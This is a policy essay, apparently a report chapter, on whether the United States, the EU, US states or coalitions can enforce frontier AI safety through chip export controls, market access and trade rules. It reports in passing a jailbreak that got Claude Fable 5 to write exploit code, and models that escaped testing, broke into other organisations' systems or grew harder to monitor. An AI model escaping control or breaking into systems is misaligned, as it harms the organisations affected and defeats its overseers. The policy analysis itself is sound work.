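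## Does the United States have the power to lead, and how has it used it?

A government has stronger means of restraint than a developer that pauses on its own, because it can forbid a sale that both parties want. In June 2026 the United States cut foreigners off from two American models, and in November it restricted the computing power that data centres anywhere may rent to Chinese companies.

Neither measure necessarily counts as leadership on safety. A government that withholds access to enforce a safety rule has to tell others how to regain it, for instance by passing a test or admitting inspectors. If improving safety would not restore access, the restriction may still protect the country imposing it, but it gives foreign developers no reason to be more careful.

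### What can the United States withhold?

US power is greatest in chips. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the most powerful AI chips but depend on companies in friendly countries to make them.

| Stage | Main companies outside the United States |
|---|---|
| Machines for making chips | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Manufacturing the processors | TSMC (Taiwan) |
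| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) |

American law reaches these companies through the foreign direct product rule, which, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, covers goods made entirely abroad if they are based on an American design or made with American software or equipment. TSMC uses American equipment, so it needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer. In December 2024 the department extended the rule to foreign chip-making machines that contain even one American chip, and it presumes that all of them do. Some now need a licence to go anywhere in China. Nearly all the others need one only if the buyer is on a list of factories that the department links to advanced chips.

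The chip controls still depend partly on allies' consent, as the controls on nuclear exports did in the 1970s. In 2023 the United States added more chipmaking machines to its controls, apparently to match restrictions in Japan and the Netherlands, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. If those two governments had let their companies keep selling to China, American toolmakers would have lost business, and Chinese factories might have lost little.

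The government can also cut off access to American models. Developers usually keep their best models on servers and sell access over the internet, so they can shut out a customer within hours. This does not work for open-weight models.

Rented computing power was harder to control. A Chinese company barred from buying a chip can rent one in a data centre in a third country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

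The United States has a large lead by most measures. In 2025 it had about five times China's share of the world's AI chip cluster performance. But export controls on chips work only if the government enforces them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the Biden administration had published in its last days. Financial Express' *US closes loophole* reports that for nearly a year afterwards, Chinese companies may have been able to buy advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia said it had not been free to make such sales, because the department had told it by letter that it needed a licence. The department later closed the gap, but it did not make data centres stop using the chips they already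 had.

### Why did Claude Fable 5 disappear for 18 days?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. He had revoked the Biden administration's order on AI 17 months earlier (PPC Land, 2026). A week after the new order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it for cyber defence. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

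Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On the afternoon of 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier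 model.

Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same attack code, including several of its own weaker models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government gave the company only verbal evidence against it.

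On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and help writing a voluntary industry standard. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the government's concerns,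 particularly about foreign users.

The order probably improved safety somewhat, since it led to a better filter and closer government testing. It also showed how quickly Washington can coerce a developer under its jurisdiction. But it did not enforce a common safety rule. There was no published standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, so other developers could not learn from the case what to avoid. The order also sorted users by nationality, so its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but barred a British hospital from doing so.

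Officials described the outcome largely in national terms. Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, spoke of "America First". In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. Axios describes the result as an ad hoc system of regulation.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a law with a transparent procedure. It has begun to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Severity would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of task it helps with, and how easily someone could find it and turn it into an attack. Foreign developers and governments could adopt such a scale, like other shared testing methods,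 without giving up much.

The episode may have made foreign governments less willing to rely on the United States. Their companies and public services lost a product overnight because of a flaw that, if Anthropic is right, was minor, and they had no say in the decision. China is offering an alternative. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. As Ikenberry argues about leading states, weaker countries have less reason to resist a powerful one that accepts limits on what it can do to them.

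### What is the November chip rule for?

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released a rule on rented computing power that took effect three days later. The rule's stated purpose, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to prevent certain foreign actors from using computing power based on American technology "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

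The United States now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or about 20 other places. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export without a licence. A data centre's owner can't stay below the limit by spreading the work over linked sites. If the centre won't say who its customers are, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. Centres that already serve such customers on a large scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

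The November rule also tightens the checks on chip factories. When the department closed the earlier loophole, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, warned that TSMC and its competitors still did not have to make sure they weren't making AI chips for Chinese front companies. Factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. This also burdens friendly countries, since Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

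Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, because BIS thinks the chips are especially likely to end up with prohibited users there. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what officials will consider:

- the effect on American national security and foreign policy
- how good the country's own export controls are
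- how well it works with BIS on enforcement

None of these concerns how a developer tests its models. A careful Chinese laboratory faces the same restrictions as a reckless one.

The exemptions don't depend on safety testing either. A data centre may serve Chinese companies without the new licence if it provides computing power only for systems that recommend products or content. In the five countries, buyers with an American headquarters or parent company need no licence as long as the supplier reports the sales each month. BIS may trust American companies more because they are easier for it to punish, but the exemption also lets an American cloud company expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

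The government also dropped the Diffusion Rule's control on exports of model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy of a model. The theft or transfer of a dangerous model is a safety problem no matter who owns the chips, so a rule written mainly for safety would probably have kept some version of this control.

The November rule could still reduce the danger by slowing the development of powerful models in China. That depends on whether slower Chinese progress makes American companies more careful or leaves Chinese companies with less time and money for safety. The rule may also make agreement with China harder. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new curbs could test the détente between the two countries.

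BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split inside the government. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had earlier supported a bill that would give it power over remote access to chips, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to have that power, but the bill has not passed into law. A court might therefore decide that BIS has exceeded its authority. Abroad, the government is relying on threats to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or to put companies there on its trade blacklist.

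### Will Washington bind its own companies?

The United States has agreed safety measures with its developers, though without making them compulsory. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

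1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

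The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but it sets no date.

The Accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor and does not prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditor therefore has the same conflict of interest as a ship inspector paid by the shipowner, and two companies could both pass after different tests. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would help make the tests more consistent.

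Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is supposed to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will introduce its controls. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee review its compliance.

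These dates at least let the public see who is late. The Accord still resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, which had no effective penalties, but the Accord included outside auditing from the start. The June order might also serve as an unspoken threat, because a company that ignored its auditor would know that the government can stop the sale of its model, much as nuclear operators knew that a regulator could close their plants. However, the nuclear regulator had permanent inspectors and published rules, and it did not work for a president who had promised to let the industry police itself.

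Trump was more hostile to international rules. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect, he told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", and added that the United States would not allow it to happen. He does not reject all precautions or all contact with Beijing. In the same speech he said that the technology had some bad elements that required careful management, and his government has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. But promising to prevent common rules goes further than refusing to pay for them, because other countries cannot easily regulate frontier AI if the state where most of the leading developers are based objects.

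The administration does want to lead, but mostly in the sense of being ahead, whereas Kindleberger's leading state accepts losses to keep a common system working. The administration's 2025 strategy, as Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* summarises it, aims to win the "AI race" and to have allies support American efforts to stay ahead of China. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, so its advice could still change the policy.

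### Does being ahead make AI safer?

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), the policy analysts Keegan McBride and Adam Thierer argue that American superiority is the best protection. They agree that countries should talk about AI safety, but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept binding limits.

They expect other states to cheat on such limits. They argue that countries break their promises when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that authoritarian countries would use the time to catch up. If China then overtook the United States, it could shape AI around the world in ways that weaken privacy and accountability.

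McBride and Thierer also doubt that anyone could write an AI treaty or check that countries were following it. People within a single country disagree about what makes a model safe or "aligned", so countries with different values are even less likely to agree. Nuclear treaties had a clear goal, and nuclear weapons required rare or bulky materials that inspectors could look for. To check an AI model, inspectors might need access to its code and data, which companies and governments will not want to show a rival.

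Checking does seem hardest between rivals, and the case for a lead is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. A developer nine months ahead can spend three months on safety and stay ahead, while one level with its rival would fall behind if it waited a week. But a lead only helps if the developer uses some of that time for safety, as Anthropic did when it delayed training by six weeks. The country's lead over China gives American developers no time to spare if each treats the others as its main competition.

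Events in 2026 also count against relying on superiority alone. The models that broke into other organisations during testing came from leading American developers. McBride and Thierer thought AI was unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats, but by June 2026 American officials were increasingly worried that criminals or hostile states could use frontier models to develop biological weapons or automate cyberattacks. Secrecy has become a slightly smaller obstacle within the United States, since Anthropic has promised the government early access to its models.

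The claim that countries cheat is too general. Iraq and North Korea broke the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most members have kept it, partly because inspectors and powerful states made cheating risky. Cooperation on AI depends on whether inspectors and powerful states can do the same there. Openly pursuing superiority could make that less likely, because a rival that expects to be permanently dominated has a strong reason to hurry and little reason to disclose its work.

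### Could the United States trade chips for safety?

Belfield proposes using the control over chips to enforce safety rules. Each government would first require domestic companies planning very large training runs to notify it and later submit a risk assessment. These companies would also have to protect their models against theft, open their data centres to auditors and let outsiders test models before release. An international agency would check that each country enforced these rules. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries that had not passed this check could not import the most advanced chips. A registry would give every chip a unique number, and random audits would help show whether anyone had diverted it.

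The November rule already includes some of what Belfield's plan would need. Suppliers have to find out who uses the chips, and some have to report each sale. The main change would be to decide whether a company qualifies by its government's safety rules, which can change. At present, whether it faces the restrictions depends largely on where it is headquartered, which it can't easily change.

Suppose American chips are worth 10 points to a country and the best substitute is worth 3. Losing access would leave the country 7 points worse off. If following the safety rules would leave it 4 points worse off, it will adopt them to keep the chips. But if the substitute improves until it is worth 7, losing access would leave the country only 3 points worse off, and it will refuse the rules.

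The same threat would not work on China, because the United States already denies it the best chips whatever its developers do. Washington would have to offer to restore some access. With a substitute worth 3, China would gain 7 from access and lose 4 by following the safety rules, so it might accept. The United States would then have a safer but stronger rival. Whether it should agree depends on whether the added safety matters more than the added strength. Amodei would keep the controls. Belfield's plan is therefore easier to apply to countries that still buy American chips, such as Malaysia or Brazil, than to China, the only country whose developers come close to matching American ones.

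The United States would also have to accept rules like these itself. In 2024, Belfield counted it among the countries with government policies for frontier AI, partly because of the Biden order that Trump later revoked. The main replacements, the review and the Accord, are both voluntary. Other countries might reasonably ask why they should pass binding laws to obtain chips from a country that has no such federal law.

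### How long will the leverage last?

Control over a model lasts only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. Epoch estimates that Chinese developers lag by seven months. If the June order had stayed in force and no other model had matched Fable when it appeared, a Chinese developer might therefore have offered something similar by early 2027, perhaps as an open-weight model. The gap was already small in some respects. In June, Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answers when Fable's filters block a request.

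Withholding a model can extend the delay a little by keeping its outputs from Chinese developers. But withholding it for long would also keep it from American and allied customers, who could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

Control over chips should last longer, since a chip factory is much harder to copy than a model. China's main substitutes come from Huawei, which designs AI chips, and SMIC, which manufactures them without ASML's most advanced machines. Zhipu's reported delays suggest that export controls are hurting Chinese developers, although the American lead in models is only about half what IFP would expect from the gap in computing power. Better algorithms could reduce the value of chips further, and Belfield concedes that his plan would make much less sense if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips.

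The controls also help Huawei. Chinese companies that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips have to buy from a domestic supplier, which then has more money to improve its products. And China can retaliate, because it processes many of the rare earths and other minerals that manufacturers elsewhere need.

An American offer of chips in return for safety rules is therefore probably worth more to China now than it will be later. But if Chinese leaders expect their own chips to improve quickly, they have a reason to wait rather than accept permanent inspections for chips they may soon be able to make themselves.

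## Can a large market set AI safety rules for developers elsewhere?

The European Union can cut a foreign developer off from European customers, though not from Nvidia's chips. This kind of leverage has sometimes changed what companies sell worldwide. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out that after the EU required a common charging socket, Apple adopted it globally.

The law professor Anu Bradford (2012) named this the Brussels effect and argued that the EU could spread its rules abroad without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. The effect is *de facto* when companies follow European rules in countries that don't require them. It is *de jure* when foreign governments copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local competitors to face the same burden.

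### When do companies apply European rules everywhere?

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The market is so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
2. The government has the staff and institutions to write good rules and enforce them.
3. It has the political will to make the rules strict.
4. Whatever it regulates cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go to another country.
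5. Companies would rather keep one standard for all markets than a separate one for each.

Bradford thinks the fifth condition best explains why some rules spread and others don't. A company may keep one standard for legal reasons. For example, two global companies can't merge in some countries and stay separate in others. A company may also be technically unable to separate its services, or find separate versions too expensive. She calls the EU a "global hegemon" in regulation, although it relies on companies' self-interest and doesn't have to coerce other governments.

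Suppose a developer earns $15 billion a year in profit, including $3 billion in the EU, and the EU introduces a new safety rule. If the developer leaves the EU, it loses the $3 billion. Complying only in the EU costs $0.5 billion, because the developer has to maintain a separate version of its model. Complying everywhere costs $0.4 billion. The developer complies everywhere, and people in Brazil and Japan get the safer model too.

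Now suppose the rule also requires a test that delays the release of each year's new model by two months, and that the developer loses two months' profit in each market where it delays the release.

| The developer's choice | Yearly cost without a delay | Yearly cost with a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the EU | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Comply only in the EU | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
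| Comply everywhere | $0.4 billion | $2.9 billion |

The developer will now release the model elsewhere first and let Europeans wait. A single version saves only $0.1 billion, and about three days of delay would lose the developer that much profit outside the EU. If it could not separate the two markets, it would leave the EU once the delay passed about two months. The fifth condition can therefore drive a company out of a market as well as spread the market's rules.

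Some companies have behaved much as the example predicts. According to Lancieri and colleagues, Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe and blamed legal uncertainty. They may have exaggerated the difficulty in the hope of getting the rules changed, but European customers still had to wait.

The example also suggests which safety rules could spread. A developer has only one set of master files for a model, so protecting them better against theft to satisfy the EU benefits everyone. Retraining a large model for one market would be very expensive, so a rule about training would probably change the model everywhere. But a developer can easily add a filter or warning for European users alone, or release the model to them later.

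### How good was the early forecast?

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's theory to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread both through companies and through foreign laws. They expected the strongest effect on companies to come from the rules for "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. These products made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market.

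They were less sure about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build many products. They foresaw that the EU might add rules for these models, which the draft did not treat as high-risk. They thought the rules might spread if compliance required changes early in a model's development, because a developer that wanted a different version for other markets would then have to maintain two models from that point on.

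Their main forecast is still untested because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Most are now due in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models came first. Their prediction that the United States was unlikely to adopt stricter legislation than the EU was right, at least at the federal level. Their confidence in the EU's regulatory capacity looks more doubtful now that the EU has to examine frontier models with a small staff.

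Others doubt that the effect is happening. Chatham House, a British think tank, says the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI", and that many countries that might have copied the EU have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States and China. Lancieri and colleagues consider the effect unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now treat AI as a matter of national security and industrial policy.

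The Centre for European Reform disagrees in *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*. It argues that the main causes of the effect remain largely intact, since Europe is still the world's largest importer of digital services and no other global standard has replaced the European ones. If the effect fades, the Centre would blame European lawmakers for trusting in their influence and writing poor rules. All these judgements mainly concern foreign laws or technology in general. The narrower question for frontier AI is whether American and Chinese developers have changed what they do.

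### What does the AI Act require of frontier developers?

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. All such developers must keep certain documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

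A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral as signatories, but names no Chinese company. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the law, but has to show its compliance in another way. Signatories promise, among other things, to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable.

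The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As a last resort, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its recall.

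For a developer with $40 billion in yearly turnover, the largest fine would be $1.2 billion. If complying costs $0.4 billion, the fine alone justifies that expense only when the chance of having to pay it is more than one in three. If the developer could lose the $3 billion EU business, a chance of about 13 percent would be enough. The Commission therefore doesn't have to catch every violation, but developers must believe it would catch some and be willing to act.

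Staffing makes that harder to believe. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports. The whole office employed about 125 people in October, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The policy group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

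### What has the Commission done with its powers?

American developers' incident reports to the European Commission are the clearest sign that the law affects them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They did so in July, just before the Commission gained the power to fine them. Incident warnings are the second of the four levels of cooperation, so the law has helped produce a form of cooperation that governments might otherwise have had to negotiate.

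But the reporting was incomplete. In May, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the legally required report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law covered the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future incidents.

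The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, published by Mondaq, gives the date as 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, gives 24 August. Some requests covered how developers protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the office can test a model itself.

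In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

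These rules do not seem to have led to any fines or recalls yet. In an open letter in November, researchers, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, so the EU needs its own way to check claims about computing power and test results.

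Four months is a short time to judge an enforcement system. So far, the EU has obtained information from foreign developers, but there is little evidence that it has made any of them build a model differently, let alone slow down.

### Can the EU regulate a model that nobody sells?

Most of the models that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during testing, before or apart from any public sale. The Commission says a developer's duties begin with "its large pre-training run" and last until it retires the model. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

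Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the law. They argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that experts have no clear consensus. The Act resembles a product-safety law, and many of its concepts depend on a company placing a product on the market. A model that escapes from a laboratory may harm a European hospital without ever having been placed on the market.

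A developer might sell one model in Europe and keep a more powerful one for its own researchers. The European Commission can threaten to stop sales of the first model, but it is unclear whether it may do so because the second is dangerous. That power would give the developer a reason to be careful with both models. Without it, the developer could avoid the law by keeping its riskiest work internal.

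Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its threat affects only companies that sell in Europe or have assets there. A laboratory in China that serves only Chinese customers has no European business to lose. Bradford's fourth condition fails here because, although European customers cannot easily move, developers can train a model in almost any country with enough chips and electricity.

A law could instead apply based on where a model might do harm. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a British law should cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. Such a law could cover a model that had not been released. But a British court would still need something it could seize from a foreign company that ignored the law.

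A recall would do little about open-weight models. Caputo and colleagues suggest offering developers of these models free evaluations and safety certificates to give them a reason to take part. The AI Act also does not cover systems that a company places on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes.

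Market access is a better tool for the less demanding kinds of cooperation. The EU can require test results, security measures and incident reports from companies that want European customers. But an agreed limit on development would also have to bind laboratories that sell nothing in Europe.

### Will political pressure soften the rules?

After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under its Digital Markets Act, a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A fine under the EU's AI rules would probably provoke a similar response, since most of the leading developers that sell in Europe are American.

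Industry and some member states have pressed the EU as well. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million a year. France and Germany successfully lobbied for weaker requirements on foundation models because they feared for their companies' competitiveness. The EU has also shelved a separate plan to make it easier for victims to hold AI companies liable.

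The delay to the high-risk rules did not directly affect the Commission's powers over frontier developers, according to Lawfare. The EU brought those powers into force on schedule, shortly after the threat over the Google fine. So far, pressure has weakened the rest of the EU's AI policy more visibly than its frontier rules. But the Commission has not yet had to choose between a large AI fine and a trade dispute. That choice will teach developers more about how firmly it will enforce the rules than the text of the law does.

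The United States also has more direct leverage because it can stop American companies from giving Europeans their best models. After the American export-control orders in June, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Such restrictions make models harder for EU regulators to test. They also weaken the EU's threat to ban a company from its market, since a company that Washington has already forbidden to sell there loses nothing from an EU ban.

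American politics may become less hostile. According to Uuk, the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and the Commission renewed its push for a global agreement. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, expected talks with Congress to take time, and Trump still controls trade and export policy.

### What can New York and Illinois do?

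A state within a country can use its market in the same way. New York and Illinois have adopted laws for frontier developers, although most of these developers are based in California. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

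Few American developers could afford to give up customers in New York City, and the effects of a publication rule are especially hard to confine to one state. Once a developer posts its safety plan online for New Yorkers, investors in London and regulators in Brazil can also read it and notice if the company departs from it. The state's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and more for later ones, are tiny for such companies, so compliance depends heavily on publicity and on companies' unwillingness to break the law openly.

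State laws can also lead to national ones. Siegmann and Anderljung thought European ideas were most likely to reach American federal law through the states, because companies facing many state laws may lobby Congress for a single rule. OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory national rules is consistent with this, although a company may also want a national law to replace stricter state ones.

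Trump cannot credibly accuse New York of robbing American companies for Europe's benefit. But Congress can override state laws, though not EU laws, and a 2025 Republican budget bill for a time included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The states' influence therefore depends on whether the federal government is willing to let their laws stand.

### Could countries refuse to trade with unsafe AI jurisdictions?

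A group of countries could use their combined markets to change what other governments require of developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or projects. Inspectors would check whether a government's civilian AI rules met a common standard and whether it enforced them. Members could then ban imports from any country whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified jurisdiction.

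This addresses the main weakness of the EU's approach. To keep its certificate, a government would have to supervise every civilian AI project on its territory that the standard covered, including models that a company used only internally. It would have a reason to supervise even a laboratory with no foreign customers, because that laboratory's carelessness could cause the country's exporters to lose access to foreign markets.

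Suppose a country makes $30 billion a year in profit from selling such goods to members, and supervising its developers properly would cost $10 billion. It would do better to supervise them. But if the members are small and the country makes only $5 billion from them, it would do better to lose their business. As with the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, the threat becomes stronger as more countries join.

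But the threat to ban AI-related imports is harder to believe than the one in the ozone treaty, because most of these imports would not undo the members' own efforts, as foreign CFCs would have. A car designed with a badly supervised AI model may be no more dangerous than any other car. A country that bans it gives up a cheaper product and gains only if the ban changes the exporter's policy.

Customs officers would also have to identify which goods involved uncertified AI. As more companies use AI for design, accounting and customer service, that could eventually include nearly everything a country exports. The ban would then amount to a general trade embargo, which members would hesitate to impose on a large partner. They might instead certify governments that had passed the right laws but did little to enforce them, which is how many governments treated the money-laundering rules.

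The proposal could work well against a small country that wanted to attract developers with lax rules, since that country would lose far more than the members. It would be much harder to use against the United States or China. Members would have to give up many American or Chinese products, and either country could retaliate, so it would probably need at least one of them to join before it could put much pressure on the other.

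## Can the United States and China, or a coalition, lead together?

A trade ban could do least against the United States and China, which together had about 90 percent of the world's AI chip cluster performance in May 2025, by Segal's figures. If both restrained their developers, no third country could quickly take their place. The two might therefore be enough to sustain even an agreed limit on development, as long as each gains more than it loses by restraining its own developers and each would soon notice if the other cheated.

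### How much does rivalry change the calculation?

In the earlier example of two states that repeatedly share a cost, each gained 10 a round by cooperating and 12.5 by cheating. Neither cared what the other received. Suppose now that each government counts half of its rival's gain as a loss to itself. Cooperation is then worth 10 − 5 = 5. Cheating is worth 12.5 plus another 1.25, because the cheated state loses 2.5. Cooperation holds when

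5 ≥ 13.75 × (1 − d^T),

where d is how much a government values the next round and T is the number of rounds before it notices cheating. This simplifies to d^T ≥ 0.64, compared with 0.2 before.

| Rounds before the other state notices | Smallest d without rivalry | Smallest d with rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Without rivalry, a government that saw a one-in-three chance each round that the AI race would end for good could keep the agreement even if cheating took three rounds to detect. Rivalry would shorten that limit to one round. If the government counted all of its rival's gain as a loss, cooperation would be worth nothing to it, and it would not keep the agreement however quickly cheating was detected.

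The United States would also probably give up more than China. During a joint pause in training, Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on sale. President Trump seems to agree. He told reporters in September that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. China could in principle compensate the United States in another field, such as by guaranteeing supplies of critical minerals.

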